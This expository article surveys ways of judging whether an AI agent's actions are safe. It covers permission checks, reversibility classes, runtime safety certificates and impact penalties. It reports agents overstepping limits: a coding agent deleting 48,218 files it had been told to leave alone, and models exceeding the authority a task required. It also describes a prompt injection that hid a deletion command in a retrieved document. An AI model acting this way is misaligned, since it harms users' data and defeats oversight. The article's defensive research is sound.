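# Judging the Safety of an AI Agent's Action from Local Information

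## What it means to judge an action from local information

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. It reads the result of each action and then acts again. An evaluator has to judge whether these actions are safe. The evaluator may be a person who approves commands, a program that filters them, or another model that checks the agent's work. Most evaluators rely on local information: what the user asked for, what the agent has done so far, the command it proposes and the immediate result.

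Critics of this practice say it misses some harms. An action can hurt people who had no part in the task, do damage that shows only weeks later, or add to a burden that becomes serious only because thousands of agents act alike. The objection draws on two older problems, the difficulty in machine learning of writing down an objective that covers everything people care about and the problem in economics of harm to third parties.

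### The basic terms and a deleted folder

The discussion uses one invented example throughout. A developer asks a coding agent to free disk space on a shared server. The agent finds an old folder and deletes it. It then runs the project's tests, which pass, and reports success. But another team's monthly job reads that folder. The job fails at the end of the month, and someone has to trace the failure to the deletion. The session also used electricity in a data centre the developer has never seen.

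The state is the complete condition of the world at a given moment, including every file, every scheduled job and the load on the power grid. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent, such as a directory listing or the output of a test. An action is what the agent does next, such as running a command that deletes a folder. In simple models of decision-making, the agent sees the whole state. In a more realistic model, the partially observable Markov decision process, it receives only observations and must choose based on everything it has observed so far, as a coding agent on a shared server does. The time horizon is how far into the future an evaluation extends, which may be one step, the rest of the session or a year.

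Local information is what an evaluator has when the agent acts: the request, the history so far, the proposed action and the part of the world it can observe. The amount varies by evaluator. A filter that reads only the command has less than a gateway that also has a list of who owns each folder. The evaluation boundary separates the effects an evaluation counts from those it ignores, in space, in time and across affected parties. In the example, the test suite sets that boundary almost by accident, around one project, a few minutes and one developer's interests.

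An evaluation of an action has to limit which effects it counts. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of attempts to build agents that change the world as little as possible, Naiff and Goel (2023) observe that lifting a finger can alter the weather, or delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. Nobody wants an agent to weigh such effects, so Naiff and Goel propose counting only those that the agent's model of the world can predict. But the choice of which effects to count also depends partly on whose losses matter. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, discussed an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water is ordinary, but they may if it is special in some way. Krakovna thought it probably impossible to build a useful measure of impact that contains no information about human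 preferences.

### Four ways for a fact to be missing

A fact that bears on safety can escape the evaluator in four ways, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

An evaluation may leave out an effect of an action because it falls outside the evaluation's boundary, in another place or on another party, even if the effect is immediate and measurable. Economists call an effect on third parties an externality, and an external cost when it harms people who neither took the action nor agreed to it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the energy and water use of data centres as an external cost, since it affects the general population whether or not they have anything to do with AI. It also concedes that AI's share is hard to separate from that of other computing, and that the harm depends on the local grid and water supply.

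A deferred effect appears only after the evaluation has ended. Some methods compare two predicted futures over a fixed number of steps. In one, the agent takes the action and then does nothing more, and in the other, it does nothing from the start. Naiff and Goel note that the window has to be long enough to include delayed effects. With a window of thirty steps, the comparison leaves out any harm that occurs at step thirty-one, however large.

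An action's safety may depend on what other agents do. When several agents share a world, their combined actions determine the next state, so one agent's action has no fixed effect. Suppose a power line has room for a thousand simultaneous sessions. The thousand-and-first overloads the line, even though it draws the same current as the harmless four-hundredth and looks the same when examined alone. Harm that arises only when many individually harmless actions occur together is an aggregate effect.

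The decisive fact may also already be true but unobserved, in which case the evaluator can find it by looking in the right place, without forecasting anything. In a real case that came to light in September 2026 and resembles the invented one, a developer had told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report that retells the developer's own account, ten tasks went smoothly. In the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test copy containing 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. The agent did not recognise them as pointers, followed them and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the stored history from which the developer might have restored them. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due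 to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same cause, using the Windows name for such pointers. Windows marks junctions as different from ordinary folders, so they could have been identified before the first deletion.

The costs of the deleted folder sort as follows.

| Cost | Gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The other team's job fails | Unobserved; also after the horizon | The job already relied on the folder, but ran only at the month's end |
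| The session uses electricity | Outside the boundary | The tests do not count power |
| Many sessions together strain the grid | Depends on what others do | One session's draw is too small to matter |
| A person traces the fault | Outside the boundary; also after the horizon | The work comes later and falls on someone with no part in the task |

The failed job has two entries because there were two chances to catch it. On the day of the action, a search of the scheduled jobs for the folder's name could have shown that the job depended on the folder. Without that search, only an evaluation that ran to the end of the month would have found the damage. The time spent tracing the fault is part of the oversight load, which is the human time and attention needed to check, correct or undo what agents do. Preventing the failure would save that time, but the agent would use slightly more electricity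 to search first.

### Side effects and externalities

Machine learning researchers have studied part of this problem under the name of side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) includes side effects among five practical research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harm caused by poor design. Its example is a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and no designer can list every such disruption. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain.

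In this discussion, Amodei and colleagues made the comparison with economics, writing that avoiding side effects is a proxy for what people really care about, avoiding negative externalities. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to prevent it. One remedy they sketched was an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. They also considered having the agent model the interests of everyone its actions affect, but judged practical systems of that kind to be a long way off.

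Side effects are a loose proxy for external costs. On AXRP, Krakovna defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective, such as breaking a vase the agent could have gone around. Deleting the folder fits this definition if the agent could have deleted something else instead. Using electricity does not fit, because every session needs it, but other people still bear whatever part of its cost the user's bill leaves out. An agent could therefore avoid every side effect and still impose external costs, which is one reason the 2016 framing does not satisfy those who now complain that AI safety research ignores physical limits.

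### The argument against local judgement

Set out in steps, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. Whether an action is safe depends on the foreseeable harm it does to everyone it affects, for as long as its effects last. (Conceptual.)
2. An evaluator who judges an action when the agent takes it knows nothing about the particular case beyond local information. (Conceptual; it follows from the definition.)
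3. Agents' actions sometimes do serious harm that turns on facts missing from local information. (Empirical.)
4. If two situations look the same locally but only one of them is harmful, a rule that uses local information alone must give the same verdict in both, and so errs in one. (Conceptual.)
5. Such situations are so frequent, or errors in them so costly, that even an evaluator with good general knowledge will often judge badly. (Empirical.)

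Conclusion: local information is not enough to judge whether an agent's action is safe.

A rule must give the same answer in two situations if the information it uses is the same in both. Suppose an old folder has the same name, size and date on two servers, but a job reads it on only one of them. A rule based only on those features will either permit the harmful deletion or block the harmless one. But this proves only that some errors are unavoidable, as they are in any judgement under uncertainty.

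There is also little doubt that harm sometimes depends on missing facts, as it did with the 48,218 files. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists other kinds of cases, in which agents can irreversibly affect physical systems, financial accounts or a person's legal standing. A taxonomy shows what kinds of harm can happen, but not how often. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about frequency and cost, which needs measurements.

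Missing facts can also make an action look less safe than it is. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) objects to tests that class an agent as safe or unsafe based on isolated tasks, because they confuse the agent's accuracy with the reliability of the larger system it works in. Its main example is an AI that audits human operators, which may make many mistakes and still improve safety if it flags things a tired person has overlooked. A local test of the auditor would count its mistakes but would not measure this benefit.

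The main replies address different parts of the argument. People who judge actions by permission and reversibility reject its opening premise, and hold that an agent can act safely without anyone adding up the consequences. Supporters of impact penalties still consider consequences, but replace the endless list of harms with one general measure of change. People who want to assess the whole system accept the conclusion, and judge the system instead of the individual action. Prices and liability address the evaluator's ignorance, since a price can make a distant cost part of the local information.

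### Judging locally with knowledge gathered beforehand

Much of the dispute arises because the word "local" is ambiguous. A judgement can concern one action at one moment and still draw on much that the evaluator learned earlier. For example, a pharmacist looking at a single prescription may refuse to combine two drugs because of what happened to other patients.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, has an exact counterpart. Write R<sub>t+1</sub> for the reward that follows the action at time t. The return is the sum of all later rewards, each shrunk according to its distance:

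G<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t+1</sub> + γR<sub>t+2</sub> + γ²R<sub>t+3</sub> + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A value function gives the return to expect, on average, after taking action a in state s and then following a policy π, the agent's rule for choosing actions:

q<sub>π</sub>(s, a) = E<sub>π</sub>[G<sub>t</sub> | S<sub>t</sub> = s, A<sub>t</sub> = a]

A learned action-value function gives a single score to one action in one state. The score estimates what will follow from the action, because it was learned from the results of similar actions in the past.

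In an invented example, deleting the folder earns an immediate reward of 1 for freeing the space. If a job needed the folder, a penalty of 20 follows on the twentieth day, with one step per day. Discounting at γ = 0.95 multiplies the penalty by 0.95<sup>19</sup>, or about 0.38, which reduces it to roughly 7.5. Deleting a folder in use then has a value of about −6.5, and a check based on that number would stop the deletion weeks before anything failed. The evaluator usually does not know whether a job reads the folder. If a fraction p of such folders are in use, the expected value of deleting one is 1 − 7.5p, which is negative once p exceeds about 13%. With a sound estimate of p, the evaluator can decide sensibly without seeing the other team's schedule, though it will still be wrong about some folders.

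The same figures show the method's limits. At γ = 0.5, the penalty shrinks to almost nothing and deletion looks harmless, because such heavy discounting in effect shortens the horizon. If the reward leaves out other teams' jobs, the value is 1 at any discount rate. If nobody has ever tracked a deletion to the end of the month, the estimate of p may be zero. An estimate of grid strain made when there were few agents will be misleading once there are many.

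Better design can narrow these gaps without closing them. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) that any model of a complex real setting is inevitably incomplete, whether people write it or a machine learns it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) compares designers to parties to a contract, who cannot specify an outcome for every state of the world. Designers leave out features that seem irrelevant but later prove to matter. Neither point shows how large the remaining error is, and it could be small in a familiar setting.

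Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that the harm in an agent's action lies in the relation between the authority it exercises and the authority the user granted, and that the text the model reads does not contain this relation. For example, whether a command to delete user 7731 is harmful depends on who asked for it and whether they had the right to. In one of their examples, the command appears in a document the agent has retrieved, presented as part of a quality test. A model specially trained to resist such attacks carried out the deletion, while the same model without that training refused. Attacks of this type succeeded against the specially trained model 78% of the time.

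The refusal is hard to reconcile with the claim that the text lacks the information needed for the judgement. The untrained model had no list of permissions either, but its general knowledge of what a quality test normally involves seems to have been enough. Li and Zhao have stronger support from ordinary work with no attacker present, where leading models kept to the least authority a task required throughout in fewer than 15% of requests. General knowledge can apparently help a model recognise a suspicious order and still be a poor guide to how much access a routine job needs. Li and Zhao would therefore have a separate mechanism check each action against a record of what the user has allowed, instead of asking the model to guess.

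## Judging by permission and reversibility instead of consequences

Some researchers want to judge an AI agent's action by whether someone with the right to authorise it did so and whether anyone could undo it, rather than by predicting its consequences. A bank clerk handles a transfer in much the same way. The clerk checks that the customer owns the account and, for a large sum, whether the bank could still recall the payment, but doesn't try to predict what will happen as a result of the transfer.

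When an agent deletes a folder, an evaluator can check right away whether the user authorized it and whether a backup exists. The consequences may take months to appear and may reach people the evaluator has never heard of. Reversibility also makes up for poor foresight, because if the developer can restore the folder, nobody needs to have predicted that another team's job would read it. On this view, an agent that stays within its authority and keeps its mistakes repairable has acted safely, even if something later goes wrong.

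### Harm as authority exceeded

Li and Zhao write the permission test as a comparison of two sets. Let auth(a) be the authority that action a uses, such as the right to delete anything in one folder, and let A be the authority the user granted. The action oversteps when

auth(a) ⊈ A,

that is, when it uses some authority outside the grant. The command itself does not reveal the grant, or whether the instruction came from the user or from a document that an attacker planted. The software around the model can settle both points, if it holds the access records and tracks where each instruction came from.

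Li and Zhao want that software to inspect every tool call and then permit it, narrow it or pass it to a person. The option to narrow matters because overreach often happens while the agent is doing what the user asked. If an agent could finish a job with either a tool that covers one folder or one that covers the whole account, a benchmark that records only whether the model complied or refused would score both choices the same. Li and Zhao would report separately whether the action does what the user wanted, whether it stays within the permissions granted and whether it is free of planted instructions. They trace part of the overreach to tool design, because broad tools often don't require the agent to name a folder or an account, as narrow tools do.

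Li and Zhao's evidence comes from three earlier studies, which they reinterpret. In one, models trained to resist planted instructions failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the model without this training. This is a good reason to look for a control outside the model, but Li and Zhao did not test whether such a control works. They also leave open how to write a grant of permission for an open-ended task. For example, the request "Free some disk space" doesn't specify any folders. If the developer has to list the permitted folders, much of the benefit of using an agent is lost, but if a model infers the list from the request, the control depends on a model's judgement again.

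### Degrees of reversibility

An authorised action can still be a mistake, so it matters what it would take to undo it. Database engineers have long paired each step of a long transaction with a later step that compensates for it. Two papers apply that idea to agents. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes, and *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five, numbered R0 to R4.

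| What undoing takes | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Idempotent | R0, no effect | Reading a file |
| Exact restoration | Reversible | R1, restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| A further action at a known cost | Compensable | R2, compensable | Cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Another person's help or open-ended effort | Compensable or irreversible, depending on the cost | R3, hard to recover | Changing who has access to a system |
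| No remedy exists | Irreversible | R4, irreversible | Sending a private document to an outsider |

In mathematics, an idempotent operation has the same effect whether it is performed once or twice, so deleting a folder would qualify. Zhai and colleagues also require an action labeled "idempotent" to leave the outside world unchanged, which excludes deletions.

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must already have the right to write it back, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. They classify an action by its most serious effect and treat an unrecognised tool as R4. They suggest letting an agent perform R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it reports them afterwards. R2 actions would need approval or an agreed budget, R3 actions would need approval each time,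 and an agent should never take an R4 action on its own.

Zhai and colleagues study users who change their minds while an agent is working. Abandoning an exactly reversible step causes little loss, while abandoning a compensable step always causes some. An irreversible step that conflicts with the new request makes it impossible to satisfy that request in full. A better model cannot remove these losses once the agent has acted. For example, it cannot unsend an email. Their method finds the earliest action that both conflicts with the new request and causes such a loss, undoes or compensates for the work from that point on, and then replans.

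They tested it on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the agent. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5. Selective undoing scored 3.07 and restarting from scratch scored 3.17, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But selective undoing discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for a restart. Knowing each action's class evidently saves work, at least when the labels are right. They were right here because the experimenters had built the tools.

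### Does the undo work?

Labels for real tools are less certain. Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft classes for 536 tools, and put 115 in R4. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. Much of the disagreement was about what to count, such as whether an outsider might have noticed the change.

Their recovery experiments give firmer evidence because they compared the state after an undo with the state before the action. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the two sets of changes kept the colleague's work, but left the file alone when both edits touched the same line. In a database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row. Deleting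 the table returned the database to exactly its original state and destroyed the row. An undo can therefore cause its own side effect, and a test that only compares the final state with the starting state will count the undo as a success.

Recovery also depends on details that a tool's name leaves out. When a closed browser tab was reopened, the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but the tested version of Safari did not. None of them restored text in a richer editor. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that the existence of an undo command does not by itself justify letting an agent act alone.

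They also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to find where their policy would have paused for approval. The policy includes a trajectory-level check, which judges an action in light of the whole sequence so far. Once the agent has read data, any call that could send data outside needs approval unless the destination is on an approved list. The policy would have stopped all 29 of the successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while a simple rule that paused on every write would have stopped 18. The difference came entirely from treating a web page visit as a possible way to leak data.

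Both rules would have required a lot of human attention. Of 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause under the new rule, and 118 under the simple one. Because the runs were recordings, they do not show whether a person would have given the right answer at each pause.

### Scoring a call by searching for its inverse

A fixed label cannot take account of the current state of a booking or an order. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks for a way to undo each change an agent proposes. A person first lists, for each tool, the other tools that can reverse or compensate for it. Before each call, the gate rebuilds the current state from the database and the agent's past calls. It then goes through the proposed calls, most recent first, and looks for an inverse of each.

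Each step of the resulting undo sequence receives a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in the entry. An inverse that works only under some condition also scores w if the condition holds, and 0 if it does not. Compensation scores w(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the share lost, for example to a cancellation fee. Actions that use something up for good, or that have effects outside the system, score 0. The whole sequence π takes the score of its weakest step u:

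φ(π) = min<sub>u ∈ π</sub> φ(u)

The gate blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, a hypothetical booking with a confidence of 0.95 and a cancellation loss of 10% scores 0.855, so the gate allows it. If the loss were 20%, the score would be 0.76 and the gate would block it.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and business. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six airline agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest did worse. The largest loss was in the shop, where one model's average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. There the gate often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want.

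The gains may owe little to the search. In a separate test on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues kept only exact inverses. The airline's tools had none, so the gate blocked almost every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may simply do better when it can't change bookings. Kang and colleagues also note that task reward does not measure prevented harm, and nobody had labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

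The blocked returns show why reversibility cannot replace permission. A customer who asks for a return has authorised it, so the shop should process it even if no tool can reverse it. An irreversibility warning should be used to require clearer authorisation rather than to forbid the action.

### Why checking each step can be enough

A stronger argument for judging actions one at a time comes from control theory. Let G be a set of safe states, and let F(s, a) be the set of all states that action a might lead to from state s. A step-level check, which judges one proposed action at a time, permits a in state s only if every state in F(s, a) belongs to G. If the agent starts in G and every state in G has at least one permitted action, the agent stays in G for as long as it runs.

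The agent is in G at step 0. If it is in G at step t, it has a permitted action, and every permitted action leads to a state in G, so it is also in G at step t + 1. By induction, it is in G at every step.

The check covers only the next step, but its guarantee has no time limit because G is chosen to exclude states from which harm can no longer be prevented. Suppose an agent has scheduled a deletion for midnight and then lost access to the server. Nothing has been deleted yet, but no available action can prevent the loss, so this state does not belong in G. Whoever defines G has to work backwards from the harm to find such states.

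The argument also assumes that the model is complete. F must include every possible result, including what other people and programs might do, and the description of a state must include every fact on which harm depends. If the description leaves out the other team's monthly job, a server with the folder gone and the tests passing may count as safe. The proof is still valid, but only for a server without that job. Several agents can also cause harm together even if each stays within its own safe set.

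### A certificate from ordinary logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) extends this reasoning to actions with uncertain results. The method puts a filter between the language model and its tools. An engineer describes the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write access and whether a person has confirmed the change. For each combination of facts s, the filter has a list D(s) of permitted actions. The list always includes halting, which hands control to a person.

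Let V<sub>k</sub>(s) be the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps, whatever permitted actions the agent chooses. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 once the agent has halted. Otherwise V<sub>0</sub>(s) is 0, and for later steps

V<sub>k</sub>(s) = max<sub>a ∈ D(s)</sub> Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′ | s, a) V<sub>k−1</sub>(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. States where this value is 0 for every k form a safe set of the kind used in the induction.

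In practice nobody knows the probabilities P, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of past work and then assume the most dangerous values consistent with the data. If the logs contain too few examples of an action, the calculation allows for any outcome on a list that the engineer supplies. The method removes permissions one at a time until the calculated risk falls within a chosen limit. Because the bound on risk covers every sequence of permitted actions, it remains valid when another language model replaces the first.

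One experiment used a small file system in which an agent could do harm by, for example, deleting files and then sending data out. The logs came from a scripted agent that never did this. A simpler filter treated the estimated probabilities as exact, certified zero risk and let an adversarial agent cause harm in every trial. The cautious filter prevented the harm and forbade only 4.2% of the possible combinations of state and action.

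Baheri and Wei then ran seven agents behind the cautious filter for 150 episodes each. Six used small open language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Without the filter, the worst agent ended 84.7% of its episodes in an unsafe state. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes had an unsafe outcome, which puts the average rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence. One model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a refusal it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. Another halted every time and never completed the task.

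These results show that the filter enforces its rules even against a model that tries to break them or has been tricked into doing so. They are weaker evidence about real servers, because the facts the filter tracks also define what counts as harm in the experiment. The method assumes that, given those facts and the action, nothing else in the history affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei deliberately removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test on the logs detected a problem in 4 of the 7 cases it could examine. They note that such a test can show that a set of facts is insufficient but cannot prove that it is sufficient. The test would also miss any harm that nobody had recorded.

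Two other assumptions matter outside the laboratory. The first is that halting is safe, which may be false when an agent is halfway through moving a database. The second is that the agent performs only one task of limited length, because the bound doesn't cover more than that. If each task had a 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure over 100 independent tasks would be 63%.

### What the laboratories tell their models

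The companies that build the models have put both ideas into their written guidance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It calls for extra care with tool calls that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It also includes the check on where an order came from, since text that a tool returns has no authority by default to give instructions.

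OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise two principles for agents that the company added in September 2025. An agent should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, which covers permitted actions, subgoals and costs. It should also minimise and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible ones and cause as little disruption as possible. The notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no change to either principle. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI likewise expects a model to fill in missing details itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

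Anthropic's guidance gives the user's permission less weight. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, says that Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm "even if asked to do so". It also says that a model should not ask more questions than a simple task needs, and that excessive caution has real downsides. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but accepts rules where mistakes are severe enough to make predictability critical. Deleting the only copy of something valuable seems to be such a case.

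Neither document is self-enforcing. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the specification, and a model can misjudge a permission it has never been shown. Written guidance still covers situations no engineer has listed, which an external gate cannot. Like the permission test, both documents are weak where an action affects third parties, because a user can accept harm to themselves but has no standing to accept it for the people who live near a data centre.

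### Spent electricity and the choice of boundary

Every action an AI agent takes uses electricity, and that use can't be reversed. A rule that forbade all irreversible effects would therefore forbid every action, including checking whether an action is reversible. A usable rule has to leave electricity out or treat it as an acceptable loss. Either way, someone has to draw an evaluation boundary by deciding which effects count against an action.

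The two classification papers do this openly. Waghmare and Sufi define "no effect" as no change within a declared boundary. Zhai and colleagues say that the time and tokens (units of text a model processes) an agent has used cannot be recovered. They leave both out of their description of the state because, they say, neither affects how far to roll back.

That is reasonable for tokens already used, but each choice also determines how many more the agent will use. In the main experiment, selective undoing discarded far fewer steps than a full restart but used about 17% more tokens, averaging 136,800 per run against 116,600. These totals include the agent, the judge and the checks for conflicts. Which method is less wasteful depends on whether the boundary of what is counted includes computing.

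A defender of the rule could treat electricity as compensable, since the user pays for it and the amount is small. The rule would then work for a single action, but a score based on the weakest step doesn't fall as small losses add up. If each of a thousand steps loses 0.1%, every step scores 0.999, and the whole sequence also scores 0.999. Multiplying the scores would give about 0.37, well below Kang and colleagues' threshold of 0.80, but would still leave out the thousands of other agent sessions drawing on the same power line. Checking permission also misses this total, which nobody has authorised even if each user has authorised their own session.

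Someone still has to decide which consequences count, but they decide once, when they write the grant, the classes or the safe set, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide again for every action. This is an advantage for deletions and payments, where the relevant records exist, but it helps little when many actions each add a small part of a large harm.

### The two questions applied to the folder

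Whether the deletion was authorised depends on who owned the folder. The agent's account may have been able to delete it, but on a shared server that doesn't prove the developer had the right to. If the folder belonged to the other team, a gate with a list of owners would have stopped the command. If it belonged to the developer's own project and the other team had come to rely on it, the deletion was authorised and the job would still have failed.

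Reversibility covers that second possibility if the copy lasts long enough. Suppose the agent deletes the folder twenty days before the monthly job runs, and the server keeps deleted files for fourteen. The deletion can be undone at first, but not by the time anyone notices the damage. Moving the folder to a recycle bin on the same disk would not help either, because it would not free any space. The agent could instead copy the folder to cheaper storage, keep it there for two months and tell the owner.

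Both checks also require knowing what a command will touch. The deletion of the 48,218 files was unauthorised because the developer had explicitly put the originals off limits. A gate that checked only the name of the test folder would still have allowed it, because the pointers inside led elsewhere. The gate would have had to follow those pointers before permitting the command. Because the agent also destroyed the stored history, the deletion would have been reversible only if there had been a backup the agent could not write to.

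With an archived copy, the other team could restore the folder and run its job again. By Waghmare and Sufi's definition, this would not be exact restoration, because an outsider's job had already run against the changed server. Someone would also have spent time finding out why the job failed. Searching the scheduled jobs before deleting the folder might have avoided that, but tests of collateral damage are needed to measure how often agents would find such a dependency.

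## Penalising an agent for its impact on the world

Supporters of impact penalties would change an agent's objective, rather than restrain the agent from outside as permission checks and safe sets do. A plan that disrupts other people's work would then score worse than a careful one. If the measure of impact is general enough, the designer doesn't need to anticipate the other team's monthly job, because destroying anything irreplaceable lowers the agent's score. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2021 and concerns agents that learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds.

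Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out a form that fits most of the proposals. At each step t, the agent receives

r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) − λ d(s<sub>t+1</sub>; s′<sub>t+1</sub>).

Here r is the task reward for taking action a<sub>t</sub> in state s<sub>t</sub>, and s<sub>t+1</sub> is the next state. The designer compares s<sub>t+1</sub> with a baseline state s′<sub>t+1</sub>, often the result of doing nothing. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the two states as a number. The weight λ sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of impact.

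A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot that could walk around a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. With a suitable λ, a robot would accept the penalty for breaking eggs to make the omelette, but not the penalty for breaking the vase to save a few seconds.

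### Three possible baselines

Doing nothing needs a definition too. These papers mostly use a no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Suppose an agent works on the shared server all morning while colleagues edit files of their own. At noon, the designer could compare the server with

- the starting state, which is the server as it was when the agent began;
- inaction from the start, which is the server as it would be at noon if the agent had been idle all morning;
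- inaction from the latest step, which is the server as it would be if the agent had skipped only its most recent action.

The starting state lacks the colleagues' edits, so comparing against it penalises the agent for them. Both inaction baselines include the edits. Inaction from the latest step also includes everything the agent did earlier, so the agent is penalised for each change only once, when it makes the change. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced this baseline in *Conservative Agency* to fix a fault in the one that assumes inaction from the start.

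### Relative reachability

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it is to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. An agent whose task requires one irreversible step then has no incentive to avoid further damage. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent had to push a box out of its way. With this measure, it pushed the box irretrievably into a corner, whichever baseline they used.

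Their alternative counts how many other states the agent has put out of reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max<sub>π</sub> E[γ<sub>r</sub><sup>N(x; y)</sup>],

where N(x; y) is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under policy π, E is the average over chance, and the maximum selects the best policy. The discount rate γ<sub>r</sub> makes distant states count as less reachable. If γ<sub>r</sub> is 1, distance doesn't matter and R is the probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states compared with the baseline:

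d<sub>RR</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>; s′<sub>t</sub>) = (1/|S|) Σ<sub>s ∈ S</sub> max(R(s′<sub>t</sub>; s) − R(s<sub>t</sub>; s), 0).

S is the set of all states and |S| is their number. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses count.

In a world with four states, a robot stands on the left or right of a room and a vase is whole or broken. In the baseline the vase is whole, and the robot can reach all four states because it could break the vase. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only two. With no discounting, the penalty for breaking the vase is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Crossing the room incurs no penalty, because the robot can cross back. If a detour around the vase would lose 0.1 of task reward and the breakage is penalised once, the detour is the better choice for any λ above 0.2.

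Deleting the old folder with no copy would also make every state that contains the folder unreachable. The agent would incur a penalty for this even if it had no information about the monthly job, and the penalty for moving the folder to cheaper storage would be much smaller. This helps an evaluator with only local information, who needs a model of the server but not a list of everyone who relies on it. The drawback is that the penalty for deleting a folder of worthless but irreplaceable files is as large as the penalty for deleting the other team's data.

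### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the return the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for the no-op, the penalty and the reward are

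PENALTY(s, a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|,

R<sub>AUP</sub>(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

R is the ordinary task reward. SCALE(s) is usually Σ<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅), the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing now. Dividing by SCALE(s) makes the size of the penalty independent of the units of the goals.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, arranging flowers and reaching the door, each worth 10 after a no-op. Walking through the vase reduces the first to 0 and raises the second to 12, because the robot is now nearer the door. The penalty counts the gain as well as the loss, so it is |0 − 10| + |12 − 10| = 12, or 12/20 = 0.6 after scaling.

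The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues reason that many goals depend on the same things, so damaging a factory's equipment makes it harder to produce almost anything somemight want from the factory, including whatever the designers failed to specify. In their version of the box test, five random goals were enough to make the agent avoid the corner.

### Future tasks

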